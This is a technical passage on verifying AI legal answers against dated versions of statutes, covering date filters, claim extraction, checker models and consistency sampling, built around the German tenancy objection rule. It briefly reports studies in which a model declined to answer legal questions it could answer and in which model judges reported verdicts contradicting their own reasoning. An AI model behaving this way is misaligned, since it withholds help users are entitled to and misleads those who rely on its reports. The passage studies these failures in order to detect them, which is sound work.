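Prior and colleagues tested how much a date filter helps. They had a language model write 697 questions from the version histories of six German statutes, including the Civil Code, the Income Tax Act and the Code of Criminal Procedure. Two senior law students and a fully qualified lawyer reviewed the questions and kept 312. Of these, 115 concern amendments made after the tested models' knowledge cutoffs. Another 113 depend on an older version of a single provision. The other 84 depend on several provisions, at least one of them in an older version.

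The models answered from memory, with web search, or with one of two kinds of retrieval restricted to versions valid on the date in the question. In one kind, the system searched passages from those versions by similarity and gave the model the full sections containing the six closest. In the other, the model picked sections from the statute's table of contents.

Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on four criteria. For three of them, the table gives the share of answers with a perfect score on the 115 questions about recent amendments. Each cell lists ChatGPT-5.1 first and Claude Sonnet 3.7 second. A legal expert independently scored 192 of the answers. The expert's agreement with the scoring model was 0.86 for the outcome and 0.55 for the choice of provisions, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement.

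| Setting | Correct outcome | Correct version | Fully correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 40% / 24% | 14% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| Web search | 47% / 63% | 17% / 56% | 3% / 17% |
| Date filter, then similarity | 83% / 87% | 75% / 70% | 50% / 51% |
| Date filter, then table of contents | 83% / 83% | 73% / 71% | 46% / 50% |

The two kinds of filtered retrieval did not differ significantly, so the search method mattered much less than the date filter. In a separate test on some of the questions, removing the date filter substantially reduced accuracy.

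About half of the answers still did not have fully correct reasoning. Many of these were close, since average scores with filtered retrieval were between 0.78 and 0.88 on every criterion. But about a quarter of the answers lost marks for the version of the rule they applied, even though the filter admitted only versions valid on the date. The search may have missed the right section in some cases, or the model may have relied on its memory. An operator who installs a date filter therefore still has to check the answers.

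The questions about older law test the reverse error. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver on 3 March 2017 without asking a judge, although one is available. This has been lawful only since 24 August 2017, so the order was unlawful. In another, which involves several provisions, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The law at the time capped liability at €1 million, but today's cap of €1.5 million would allow the whole claim. The table shows correct outcomes for three newer models, first on single-provision questions and then on multi-provision questions.

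| Model | Memory only | Web search | Date filter, similarity | Date filter, contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% / 43% | 47% / 39% | 73% / 57% | 73% / 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% / 26% | 64% / 64% | 79% / 74% | 81% / 79% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37% / 27% | 40% / 30% | 50% / 39% | 44% / 45% |

Web search did not help ChatGPT-5.2. Across the models, it worked better on recent law, with scores 0.20 to 0.24 higher for questions set after October 2014 than for earlier ones. The other settings showed no significant difference between the two periods. Web search probably does better on recent law because search engines favour current pages, which contain the current wording.

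The filter helped every model, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek v3.2 never scored above 50%, even with filtered retrieval. ChatGPT-5.2 lost points by declining to answer, including on 20 of the 84 multi-provision questions after the similarity search. The results also depend on the store being right. The store's version histories came from the private website buzer.de, so any wrong date there would have entered the expected answers too.

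### Two ways to handle old versions

*VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) keeps every version of a document and identifies which one the question is about. Its index links each document to its versions in order and labels each passage with its document and version. A language model extracts the document and version from the question, and the search covers only passages with that label. When loading a new version, the system also compares it with the previous one, and a model describes each difference. The index stores these descriptions because some questions can't be answered from any single version. For example, "Since when has an email been enough?" can't be, because neither wording of section 574b includes the date of the change.

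On 869 questions about software documentation, ordinary RAG answered 34% to 58% correctly, depending on the language model. VersionRAG answered 84% to 94% correctly, and 79% to 87% without the descriptions of changes. Most of the gain therefore came from restricting the search to the right version. With one of the four models, a plain filter on document and version labels, with no graph linking them, scored 85.5%. The graph without change descriptions scored 86.1%, and the difference was not significant. An operator who only needs the right version of a rule can probably use an ordinary index and filter it by document and version.

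On 547 questions about amended British statutes, accuracy rose from 21–26% with ordinary RAG to 68–75%. Statutes are harder because a small edit sits inside a very long text. VersionRAG also uses version labels rather than periods of validity, and leaves in-force dates to future work. To use it for the December email, an operator would have to add a step that finds the version in force on a given date.

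MemStrata, Yadav's storage system, breaks each statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "returns / must arrive within / 30 days". When a new statement has the same subject and relation but a different value, MemStrata gives the old entry an end date and stops retrieving it. This requires no similarity score or language model.

On four sets of changing facts about software, MemStrata answered 95% to 100% of questions correctly, while two conventional RAG set-ups answered 20% to 47% correctly. Much of that gap came from the RAG set-ups refusing to answer, since basic RAG reached 63% to 85% when it had to answer. MemStrata gave an outdated value in at most 3% of cases. On facts that did not change, MemStrata and conventional RAG performed about equally.

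These results come from short template sentences with one value each, where the program recognised about 97% of replacements. On messier sentences it recognised about 44%. MemStrata also treats the latest statement to arrive as the current one, which is risky for law. Loading the new section 574b in October 2024 would have retired the old wording two months early, and uploading an old PDF in 2026 would restore the signed-letter requirement. Its ledger keeps the retired entries, but Yadav did not test questions about past dates. VersionRAG keeps every version searchable, which makes it a better starting point for the tenant who objected in December 2024.

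### When the checker and the assistant share a copy

If the index still contains the old section 574b in March 2025, a checker that searches the same index will approve the demand for a signed letter and flag the correct answer. A checker that relied on the outdated English translation would make the same errors.

A more capable checker does not fix this, because the information it needs is missing. In related tests by Yadav, a rival design that detected contradictions by similarity and a language model's judgement gave outdated values in 25% to 60% of cases. When a second language model vetted the retrieved facts for relevance, the range was still 25% to 57%, because that model had no information about time either.

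How independent the checker must be depends on the fault. A checker that runs its own search over the shared index can catch a poor search by the assistant, but it will miss an outdated index. A checker with a separate index and its own loading program can also catch a failed update. If both indexes copy the same private website, however, an error on that site reaches both, and the checker can detect it only by consulting a second publisher or the gazette.

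Two simple checks catch many of these failures. The operator can keep a list of recent changes and look up each rule as it stood just before and just after the change. For section 574b, the store should return different wording for 31 December 2024 and 1 January 2025. The operator can also record when the store last compared each rule with its source. Without that date, the operator can't tell whether a rule with no end date is still in force or whether nobody has checked for a change.

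### Who publishes dated versions

The United Kingdom publishes dated versions of its amended statutes through the National Archives, from which Stuhlmann and colleagues took 355 versions of five acts. Germany has no official equivalent in machine-readable form. Whether an operator there uses a private archive or applies the amendments itself, each version should link to the amending act that produced it, so that a person can check the official wording when a date is disputed.

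Company terms often have no archive, because the new page replaces the old one. A company that runs its own assistant can solve this by requiring a start date on all new terms. An outside operator can only save copies. If a copy saved on 3 June allows returns within 30 days and one saved on 10 June allows 60, the terms changed somewhere in between, and the check should return "undecided" for a purchase on 6 June. Stuhlmann and colleagues tested such gaps by removing about three quarters of the versions from their software archive. VersionRAG then named the exact version of a change in only 20% of cases, but it still placed the change between the right two remaining versions in 85%.

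Even a complete archive of texts misses some changes in the law. De Martim gives two examples: a court decision that changes what an unaltered provision means, and a new law that displaces an old one without naming it. In the second case, de Martim argues that the system should rely on an authority's recognition of the repeal or refer the question to a person.

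## Checking an answer claim by claim against the rule text

Once the store returns the version of the rule in force, the system has to compare it with the answer. Most checkers do this claim by claim.

Suppose the tenant asks on 3 March 2025 whether the email counted, and the assistant replies: "I'm sorry about the notice. Unfortunately, your email does not count. You need a signed letter, and he has to receive it two months before the lease ends. Print your objection, sign it and post it."

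### From a reply to a list of claims

The system first splits the reply into sentences, then divides any sentence that makes more than one claim. The third sentence makes two claims, one about the form of the objection and one about the deadline.

Each claim then has to make sense by itself, because the checker will see it without the rest of the reply. For example, "He has to receive it two months before the lease ends" becomes "The landlord must receive the tenant's objection to an ordinary termination at least two months before the lease ends." *TriQua* (2026), a method for scoring factual accuracy, tests for this by having a language model read the claim alone and look for words that refer to something outside it, such as "he" or "it". The claim fails if the original text makes the reference clear, and passes if the original is just as vague.

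A claim about a rule also needs a date. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, that a claim can stand alone and still leave unclear which time interval or revision of the data it refers to. The tenancy system therefore has to write "an objection emailed on 20 February 2025" into the claim.

Next, the system drops sentences that make no checkable claim, such as "I'm sorry about the notice." Some extractors also discard questions and instructions, so they would lose "Print your objection, sign it and post it." The loss is small here, because other sentences state the same rule. But if the instruction had been the whole reply, the list of claims would be empty, and a checker that looks only for unsupported claims would pass the reply. An operator can avoid this by turning each instruction into the rule it assumes ("An objection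 needs a signed letter") and by treating an empty list as undecided.

For each remaining claim, the system finds the passage that governs it on the relevant date. A checker labels the claim as entailed, contradicted or undecided, and a combining rule turns the labels into one verdict on the reply.

### Errors in the extraction step

In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) measured errors in extracting claims, the step before checking. They used GPT-4o to run four extraction methods, including their own, Claimify, on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot.

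The better extraction methods rarely produced claims that misstated the answer. The source sentence and its context entailed 99.0% of Claimify's claims and 99.2% of VeriScore's, but only 89.1% of the weakest method's. Omissions were a bigger problem. Claimify's claims covered 87.6% of the checkable information in the answers, and VeriScore's covered 56.1%. Omitted statements are not checked, so each one could be a missed divergence.

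Missing context also changed verdicts. The researchers wrote a second version of each claim with all the context restored, then searched the web for evidence on both versions. The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the method and the search engine. Some of this may be noise, since the two searches could return different pages. But missing context could also mislead a rule checker. If the stale claim were shortened to "The declaration must be in writing", the search could return section 568, which still requires written form when a tenant ends a lease. The checker would then label the claim as entailed by current law.

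Two manual reviews found similar patterns in other systems. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a two-author review of 410 extracted claims, which found one that misstated the answer and 13 that did not make sense on their own. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), which presents a checker for biomedical answers, reports an inspection of 50 sets of claims from a small extraction model. The model had split one fact into several redundant claims in 12 sets. In 6% of cases it had invented a claim, which the checker then labelled as unsupported, producing a false alarm about something the assistant never wrote.

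An extractor can also correct an error in the answer without anyone noticing. A model that has learned the new section 574b might turn "You need a signed letter" into "You need to object in text form", and the check would then miss an error the tenant has already read. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against this by telling the extractor to copy each claim exactly as written, even if it looks wrong. That instruction conflicts with the need to resolve pronouns and add dates. A system can satisfy both by putting added words in brackets, as Claimify does, so a reviewer can see which parts came from the assistant.

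Claimify discards a whole sentence when the context does not settle which of two readings is meant. For advice about rules, marking the sentence "undecided" is safer, because the tenant has still read it.

### The tenant's reply against two versions

The reply yields three claims. This table shows the labels a correct checker would give them against the two versions of section 574b.

| Claim | Wording until 31 December 2024 | Wording from 1 January 2025 |
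|---|---|---|
| The email of 20 February 2025 is not a valid objection | Entailed | Contradicted |
| An objection has to be a signed letter | Entailed | Contradicted |
| The landlord must receive it two months before the lease ends | Entailed as the general rule | Entailed as the general rule |

Against the old wording the stale reply is flawless, so a checker that shares an outdated copy with the assistant will approve it.

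A checker can't reach these labels from section 574b alone. The old wording requires an objection "in writing" but doesn't mention a signature, and the new wording requires "text form" but doesn't mention email. *Widerspruch gegen die Kündigung und Fortsetzung des Mietverhältnisses* (Siegmund, 2024), a lecture by a German judge shortly before the reform took effect, explains that the change replaces the standard defined in section 126 of the Code with the one defined in section 126b. A checker that retrieves only section 574b should answer "undecided" on the email. If it fills the gap from training, its verdict no longer rests on the source.

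The second claim is also easy to misjudge because it contradicts the new wording only in the phrase "has to be". A signed letter satisfies text form, so a checker that only tests whether signed letters are acceptable will miss the contradiction.

### Combining the labels

An operator can require that the source entail every claim, forbid only contradicted claims, or set a minimum share of entailed claims. The same labels can pass under one rule and fail under another. In the table, the first reply is the stale one. The second correctly says that the email counts and gives the right deadline, and adds that the local tenants' association gives advice, which the Code does not cover. The third is also right about the email and the deadline but falsely adds that a notary must certify the objection. The fourth makes nine correct claims and the signed-letter error.

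| Reply | Labels | All must be entailed | None may be contradicted | At least 80% entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | 1 entailed, 2 contradicted | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Correct, with a tip | 2 entailed, 1 undecided | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| Invented notary rule | 2 entailed, 1 undecided | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| One error among ten claims | 9 entailed, 1 contradicted | Flag | Flag | Pass |

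None of the three rules gets all four replies right. The second and third replies have identical labels, so no rule that only counts labels can separate them. The operator needs to know what kind of claim is undecided, because a made-up legal requirement should stop the reply but a tip about the tenants' association should not. The percentage rule has a worse fault, because a reply with a decisive error can still pass if the assistant adds enough correct sentences.

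The strict rule also multiplies the checker's own mistakes. Suppose a checker rejects 11% of supported claims and 67% of unsupported ones, and its errors are independent. The chance that a fully correct reply of n claims receives at least one wrong rejection is

1 − (1 − 0.11)^n

A strict rule that flags a reply if the checker rejects any claim will flag 44% of five-claim replies that are entirely correct. It will flag 79% of those with one wrong claim. Requiring at least two rejected claims cuts the false alarms to 10%, but catches only 27% of replies with one wrong claim. These figures assume that the checker's errors are independent. In practice, a checker that misreads a passage will probably misjudge every claim that depends on it, so the figures show the direction of the effect more than its size.

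Luck accounts for 12 of the 79 percentage points, where the checker passes the wrong claim and flags a correct one. Shah and colleagues therefore credited a judge with a catch only if it explained that a newer document had replaced the one cited. An operator who plans to rewrite flagged answers also needs the right reason, or the rewrite will change the wrong sentence.

Strict rules for combining claim-level results can harm answers when they trigger rewriting. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system that drafts legal answers and audits every claim against its cited source. When the system required a claim-verification score of 0.95, it did not approve 92.7% of its runs, and repeated rewriting made the answers worse. In that setup, 48.1% of answers had the right conclusion and traceable citations, compared with 70.8% when the system accepted drafts after a simple check of their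 structure and kept the audit as a record for the reader.

### Three kinds of checker

Small trained models cost the least to run. The best known, MiniCheck (2024), takes a document and a claim and returns the probability that the document supports the claim. A value above 0.5 normally counts as supported. MiniCheck was trained on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims. A single probability of support cannot separate "contradicted" from "undecided", so the demand for a signed letter and the invented notary rule get the same label. In 2026 several companies released decision models, which answer any closed question with a probability for each permitted answer, so an operator can ask them to choose among "supported", "contradicted" and "undecided".

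Extract-then-check systems follow the pattern of RefChecker, also from 2024. They turn the answer into short triples of subject, relation and object, such as "objection / requires / signed letter", and a second model labels each triple against the source. The output shows which statement failed. But a plain triple has no place for a date or an "unless", so a rule can lose its conditions during extraction. *TriQua* also uses triples with qualifiers, which can hold a date such as "from 1 January 2025".

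A large language model can also act as judge. The operator gives it the question, the reply, the rule text and the label definitions, and it returns a verdict with reasons. Unlike a small model, it can follow a definition from section 574b to section 126b in one reading. Qian and colleagues run their judge in a separate context, where it sees the draft and the sources but not the drafting model's reasoning, so it cannot simply agree with that reasoning. However, the judge has the same weights as the drafting model, so it may miss the same errors.

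The wording of the judge's instructions matters when the judge applies rules. The prompt in *LOGicalThought* (2025) requires the model to write a numbered analysis before any label, and to apply an exception only if the facts prove its conditions and no stronger exception defeats it.

A judge can still give a label that contradicts its own analysis. *Time as Structure* (2026) tested language models on whether people had brought tribunal claims in time. In 6 of 21 responses from GPT models, the model concluded in its working that the claim was late but reported it as in time in the verdict field. A system that reads only the verdict field would pass such an answer.

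### Accuracy, speed and cost

The largest public test is LLM-AggreFact, which has 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets, each with a document and a human label. It is scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected, so guessing scores 50%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report that the leading single models scored 78.5% to 79.5% in mid-November 2026, and that a 9-billion-parameter model scored 77.8%. Their commercial system, which combines three models, scored 79.5%. The calculation above uses the error rates of two of those models, each used alone.

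The 11 datasets cover news summaries, meeting transcripts, Wikipedia claims and answers to general questions, but none consists of statutes or company terms. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions, every leading system scored between 59% and 61%. Professional questions about rules may be closer to that dataset than to the news summaries.

Small models have more trouble when the error is in a detail. *InFi-Check* (2026) compared checkers on a benchmark of fine-grained errors, where MiniCheck-7B scored 68.4% and GPT-4o 90.0%. On FRANK, an older benchmark, MiniCheck scored 70.8% and DeepSeek-V3.2 78.2%. The amendment to section 574b replaced one word, and these results suggest a small model may overlook that kind of difference.

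*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the trade-off between model types. One of its tasks used 2,675 answers, each paired with its source material, and 943 of them contained statements that conflicted with the source or lacked support in it. "Flagged" and "missed" refer to whole answers, and the costs use list prices.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Sound answers flagged | Faulty answers missed | Time per answer | Cost per 1,000 answers |
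|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider (decision model) | 82.7% | 3.2% | 31.5% | 0.34 s | $0.03 |
| Jev (decision model) | 82.5% | 14.4% | 20.6% | 0.28 s | $0.08 |
| GPT-6 Sol (large model) | 82.7% | 28.8% | 5.9% | 2.0 s | $4.10 |

The three judges look equal on balanced accuracy but would behave very differently in a tenancy service. The Perplexity model would rarely flag a sound answer but would let almost a third of the faulty ones through. GPT-6 Sol would stop most faulty answers but also more than a quarter of the sound ones. Checking claim by claim raises the cost, since a reply with five claims needs up to five calls. If each call repeats the full passage, GPT-6 Sol would cost around $20 per 1,000 replies.

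Combining models mostly trades one of these errors for the other. Hobbs and Hinson count evidence against a claim only when two models agree. Compared with the strictest of the three models alone, their system wrongly rejected 2.7 percentage points fewer supported claims but also caught 2.0 points fewer unsupported ones. Liu and colleagues did get a modest gain by sending the items on which one decision model was least confident to another. This added 1.9 to 3.3 points on three of five types of error, at 1% to 3% of GPT-6 Sol's cost.

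Evidence on legal text comes from smaller tests. Qian and colleagues drew 185 questions from two collections of American legal tasks, including contract clauses, and asked two people with legal training to judge 148 claims from the answers without seeing the system's labels. The annotators agreed that 80% of the claims the system flagged were not fully supported by the source. The system flagged 88% of the claims that the annotators considered under-supported. Its finer labels, which separate partial support, no support and a wrong citation, agreed only weakly with the annotators' judgments. An operator could use such an audit to decide which claims a person should read, but not to decide automatically what is wrong with them. The whole system cost 3.0 to 3.3 times as much as one well-prompted model.

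*ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on written policies that the operator supplies with each request, which resembles checking against rules that change. The task is moderating unsafe messages, and the policies describe categories that the researchers kept out of training. The score is F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of violations found. The paper's own model, in the 4-billion-parameter class, scored 86.6% in 2.6 seconds without written reasoning and 88.2% in 11.6 seconds with it. When the model chose which policies to reason about, it still scored 88.2% and took 7.5 seconds. OpenAI's SafeGuard-20b did worse with more reasoning. Its score fell from 86.7% at the low reasoning setting to 77.7% at the high setting, and its average time rose from 8 to 63 seconds.

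These scores come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the three families on legal rules. A later section covers a direct comparison between model judges and a logic solver on conditional questions.

### Exceptions and conditions

The third claim in the stale reply, about the two-month deadline, omits the exception for tenants whose landlord's letter misinformed them about the objection. That exception is in the same section as the deadline, but a checker that searches for support will stop when it finds the main sentence. *LegalHalluLens* (2026), which audits information that models extract from contracts, therefore also checks whether the source contains an "except", "unless" or "provided that" that the statement leaves out.

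A judge that finds the right exception can still misapply it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested leading models on an invented statute about spacecraft crews that contained exceptions to exceptions. When an applicant failed the main requirement, models tended to fix on that failure and discount an exemption that was sufficient by itself. They also misjudged chains of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". A judge that behaves this way would focus on the tenant's missed deadline and neglect the landlord's faulty letter. The paper limits its finding to exceptions nested three deep, and section 574b is simpler than that.

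Models can also attach a condition to the wrong part of a sentence. In *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a contract protects commercial secrets, or other confidential information designated as confidential. One model concluded that commercial secrets also had to be designated as confidential.

Some conditions are in a section that the reply doesn't address. Under section 574, a tenant cannot object if the landlord has a ground for terminating without notice, such as serious rent arrears. Siegmund notes that, according to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, it is enough that this right existed when the ordinary notice arrived, even if the landlord never used it. Section 574b entails the claim "You can object by email", but the claim is wrong for a tenant in that position. A search for passages about email and objections is unlikely to return the sentence on termination without notice. The operator can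 solve this by making the system load sections 574 to 574b and the definitions together whenever a claim concerns any one of them.

Checking a claim that something is absent takes even more text. In one of Qian and colleagues' cases, the answer stated that an agreement did not address who owns the intellectual property, and cited a clause on revenue sharing. The audit flagged the claim because that clause concerns another subject. Proving such a claim requires reading the whole agreement, just as proving that "the Code does not require a notary" requires reading the whole Code.

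Splitting an answer into very small claims can make correct advice fail the check. For example, an extractor that makes claims as small as possible would split "If your landlord told you in good time about your right to object, your objection has to arrive by 31 March" into "Your landlord told you about your right to object" and "Your objection has to arrive by 31 March." The first claim is about the facts of this case, so it cannot be confirmed from the Code, and the advice never asserted it. The second has lost its condition. The extraction procedure in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) has a separate step that restores temporal, causal and comparative relations after the split. Metropolitansky and Larson do not score methods on how finely they split, because there is no natural point at which to stop and earlier studies found no consistent benefit from finer splitting.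 For rules, the sensible unit is a requirement together with its conditions, even when that makes a long claim.

### Small words and dates

Legal meaning often depends on a modal verb. An assistant might tell the tenant, "If you miss the deadline, you lose your right to stay." But under the Code, the landlord *may* then refuse to continue the lease. Siegmund explains that refusal is the usual result, but the statute does not rule out continuation. A tenant also need not give reasons for the objection, but should supply them if the landlord asks, and may otherwise have to pay court costs even after winning. "You must give reasons" and "reasons are irrelevant" are therefore both wrong, although both share most of their words with the source.

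Negation can be mistranslated when the answer and the source are in different languages. The German *muss nicht* means "need not", but looks like the English "must not". An answer that translates it as "the tenant must not give reasons" wrongly presents something optional as prohibited.

Dates fail for a different reason, since the checker has to calculate them. "Your objection has to arrive by 31 March" is not in the Code, so the checker has to count back two months from the end of the lease on 31 May. If the assistant treats two months as 60 days, it gets 1 April, and a tenant who relies on that date is a day late. *LegalHalluLens* tests whether a notice period has exactly the right unit. Models are unreliable at the calculation itself. In *Time as Structure*, the strongest model got three of six deadlines exactly right. A checker should therefore extract the dates and the rule from the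 text and do the arithmetic in ordinary code.

### True statements that mislead

Suppose the assistant answers the tenant's question about the email with "You can object by sending your landlord a signed letter." The new wording entails this claim, but the tenant will conclude that the email failed, as it would have under the old rule. To catch this, the system must also check claims that the reply only implies, such as "The email was not enough." Identifying them requires judging how a reader would take the sentence, so the system will sometimes attribute claims to the assistant that no reader would infer.

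Every claim in the answer "Yes, an email is enough" is true, but the answer can also cause trouble by leaving something out. According to Siegmund, if the landlord denies receiving the objection, the tenant has to prove that it arrived in time. A tenant without that proof may lose, and asking for confirmation is one way to secure it.

Checks that look for omissions tend to flag too much. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, reports running a detector called Lynx-70B over 2,989 answers. Only 36% to 57% of its flags were genuine hallucinations, because it also flagged incomplete answers and refusals. GPT-5 then rechecked every flagged answer and counted only contradictions and unsupported additions. This works for measuring invented content, but a tenancy checker that did the same would ignore missing exceptions, which are among the most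 harmful errors in tenancy answers. A narrower remedy is to list the few conditions that an answer must mention for each rule and limit the omission check to those.

### What "supported" establishes

A verdict of "supported" means the checker judged that the claim follows from the passage it received. The verdict's value depends on how the system defines "supported", and definitions vary. In the legal part of *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark for invented content, a partly supported claim counts as not grounded. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), which uses Canadian case law, gives partial support a score of 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. An operator who treats every score above 0 as support will approve claims that count as not grounded under *HalluHard*'s definition.

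The verdict does not establish that the passage was the right version, that the tenant described the facts correctly, or that the reply mentioned everything that matters. It also does little to show that the reply applied the rule correctly to this case. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (Liao, 2026) compared the answers and legal citations of four models on 238 questions from Taiwan's bar examination. In criminal law, 15.2% to 21.7% of responses cited the governing provision but reached the wrong answer, and 24.0% to 42.4% reached the right answer without citing it.

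For the label to be useful later, the system has to store the grounds for it. Kekatos and colleagues call the missing record a warrant, meaning a separate statement of what a check guaranteed and on what grounds. For the tenant's email, the warrant would contain the claim as checked, the wording of sections 574b and 126b, the period when each applied, and the model that gave the label. If the landlord disputes the email in May, a lawyer can see which text the checker used and judge for themselves whether the claim follows from it.

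## Checking answers for consistency with one another and over time

Claim-by-claim checking needs the right rule text, but an operator can run some consistency checks without any, because they compare answers with one another. The operator can ask the same model the same question several times, ask it in different words, put it to a different model, or compare the answers from before and after a rule change. Disagreement is the warning sign in the first three comparisons, but after a rule change, an unchanged answer can be the warning sign. For example, an assistant that gives the same answer about emailed objections in February 2025 as in December 2024 has missed the amendment.

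### Comparing repeated answers

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) uses this variation to detect invented content without an external database. It assumes that invented details will vary from one answer to the next, while facts the model has learned will stay the same.

*SAC3* (2023) describes the usual procedure. The system first generates the answer to be checked at a low temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. It then generates several more answers at a higher temperature and measures how well they agree with the first. The score runs from 0 if they all agree with it to 1 if they all disagree.

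Semantic entropy, a related measure, groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. The procedure in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) takes the answers in turn, compares each with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is

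H = −Σ p log₂ p

summed over the groups. Suppose the system asks five times whether the tenant's email counted. Three answers demand a signed letter, one accepts the email and one demands a notary. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 1.37 bits. Five different answers would give the maximum of 2.32 bits, and five matching answers would give 0. The operator sets a threshold, say 0.9 bits, and flags anything above it.

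### Why a stale answer passes

A model trained only on the old section 574b will probably answer all five times that a signed letter is required, so the entropy is 0 and the answer passes. A newer model trained on both wordings might answer three times that the email is enough and twice that a signed letter is required. The entropy is then 0.97 bits, so the check flags the newer model even though its training data covers the current rule. Retrieval doesn't help if the index is out of date, because all five answers then draw on the same old document.

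Research on other kinds of question has found the same weakness. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples from errors that varied, and scored each detector by the chance that it rates a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. The low scores follow largely from the definition, since an error repeated in every sample has no entropy. Varying errors also became much rarer as models grew, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

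A model can therefore answer consistently and still often be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 sampled answers to each of a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement on 62% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The questions were hard and the models date from 2025, so these error rates do not carry over to tenancy advice.

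*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on questions about common misconceptions, where it scored 0.58. Models learn misconceptions from their training texts and state them with confidence, and the same is true of an old rule that still dominates those texts.

The problem can get worse within a single reply. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on unsupported claims in long answers from four small models. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on an unsupported claim that directly followed another one than on the first. If the assistant wrongly says that the email does not count, later claims based on that error may look more certain than the error itself.

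Sampling can still help against invented rules. Nicolaysen (2026), in *norregel*, asked models for amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law on stated dates. Claude Opus 5.5 gave an outdated value in 6.5% of its answers and some other wrong value in 46.4%, usually one that appeared nowhere in the provision's recorded history. If invented values vary from one sample to the next, which Nicolaysen did not test, sampling would expose many of them.

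### Rewording the question

A paraphrase check submits the same question in different words and flags the answer if it changes. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists edits whose effect a tester knows in advance. For example, replacing a word with a synonym should not change the result, but adding a negation should.

Rewording a question does not reveal that a rule has changed, because a model uses the same knowledge to answer "Did my email count?" and "Was my emailed objection valid?" Nicolaysen asked the same questions in Norway's two written standards, and the share of correct answers differed by only 0.4 percentage points. Different questions may have gone wrong in each standard, but the similar scores give no sign that rewording exposes errors. Reordering the evidence may be more useful. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable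 Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found its measurements mostly stable under paraphrase but sensitive to the order of the evidence. If a prompt contains both wordings of section 574b, swapping their order might change the answer and reveal the conflict.

### Asking another model

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, they gave the same answer about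 60% of the time.

Tan and colleagues found less overlap on questions with free-text answers. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Questions about an amended rule are probably closer to the Colombian case, because the old rule gives every model the same wrong answer.

Choosing a model from another company reduces this overlap only a little, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain with a formula. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

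p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4%. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, using classifiers that read the models' internal activations. Those correlations imply that both checkers would accept 9.8% and 8.2% of false claims, respectively. The measured shares were 9.8% and 8.9%, and a second type of classifier showed no gain. For a changed rule, the second model's training cutoff matters more than its maker, since two models trained before 2025 will both reflect the old section 574b.

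The same study uses a test that needs no known answers. It puts a claim and its opposite, such as "an email is enough" and "an email is not enough", to both models separately. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. Depending on the models and data, this exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that the models' written verdicts shared. But the test misses answers based on an outdated rule, because a model that knows only the old rule will accept one claim and reject the other.

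### Rerunning a fixed set of questions

The remaining checks rely on knowing that a rule has changed. The simplest is to run a list of questions with known answers through the whole assistant, including its index, stored answers and prompt, whenever someone amends a rule. People have to write the expected answers from the amended text, because answers taken from the assistant would contain its errors.

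The list should store both the old answer and the new one. Nicolaysen's scorer compares each reply with the provision's dated history and labels it correct, outdated, wrong or uninterpretable. An outdated reply suggests that the system relied on an old copy of the rule, whereas a wrong one suggests that it invented a rule. The list also needs questions whose answers the amendment should not change. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) has such controls in its test on Vietnam's reform of 1 July 2025, which cut the number of provinces from 63 to 34. The controls include places that kept both their name and their province, so that outdated answers can be distinguished from other errors.

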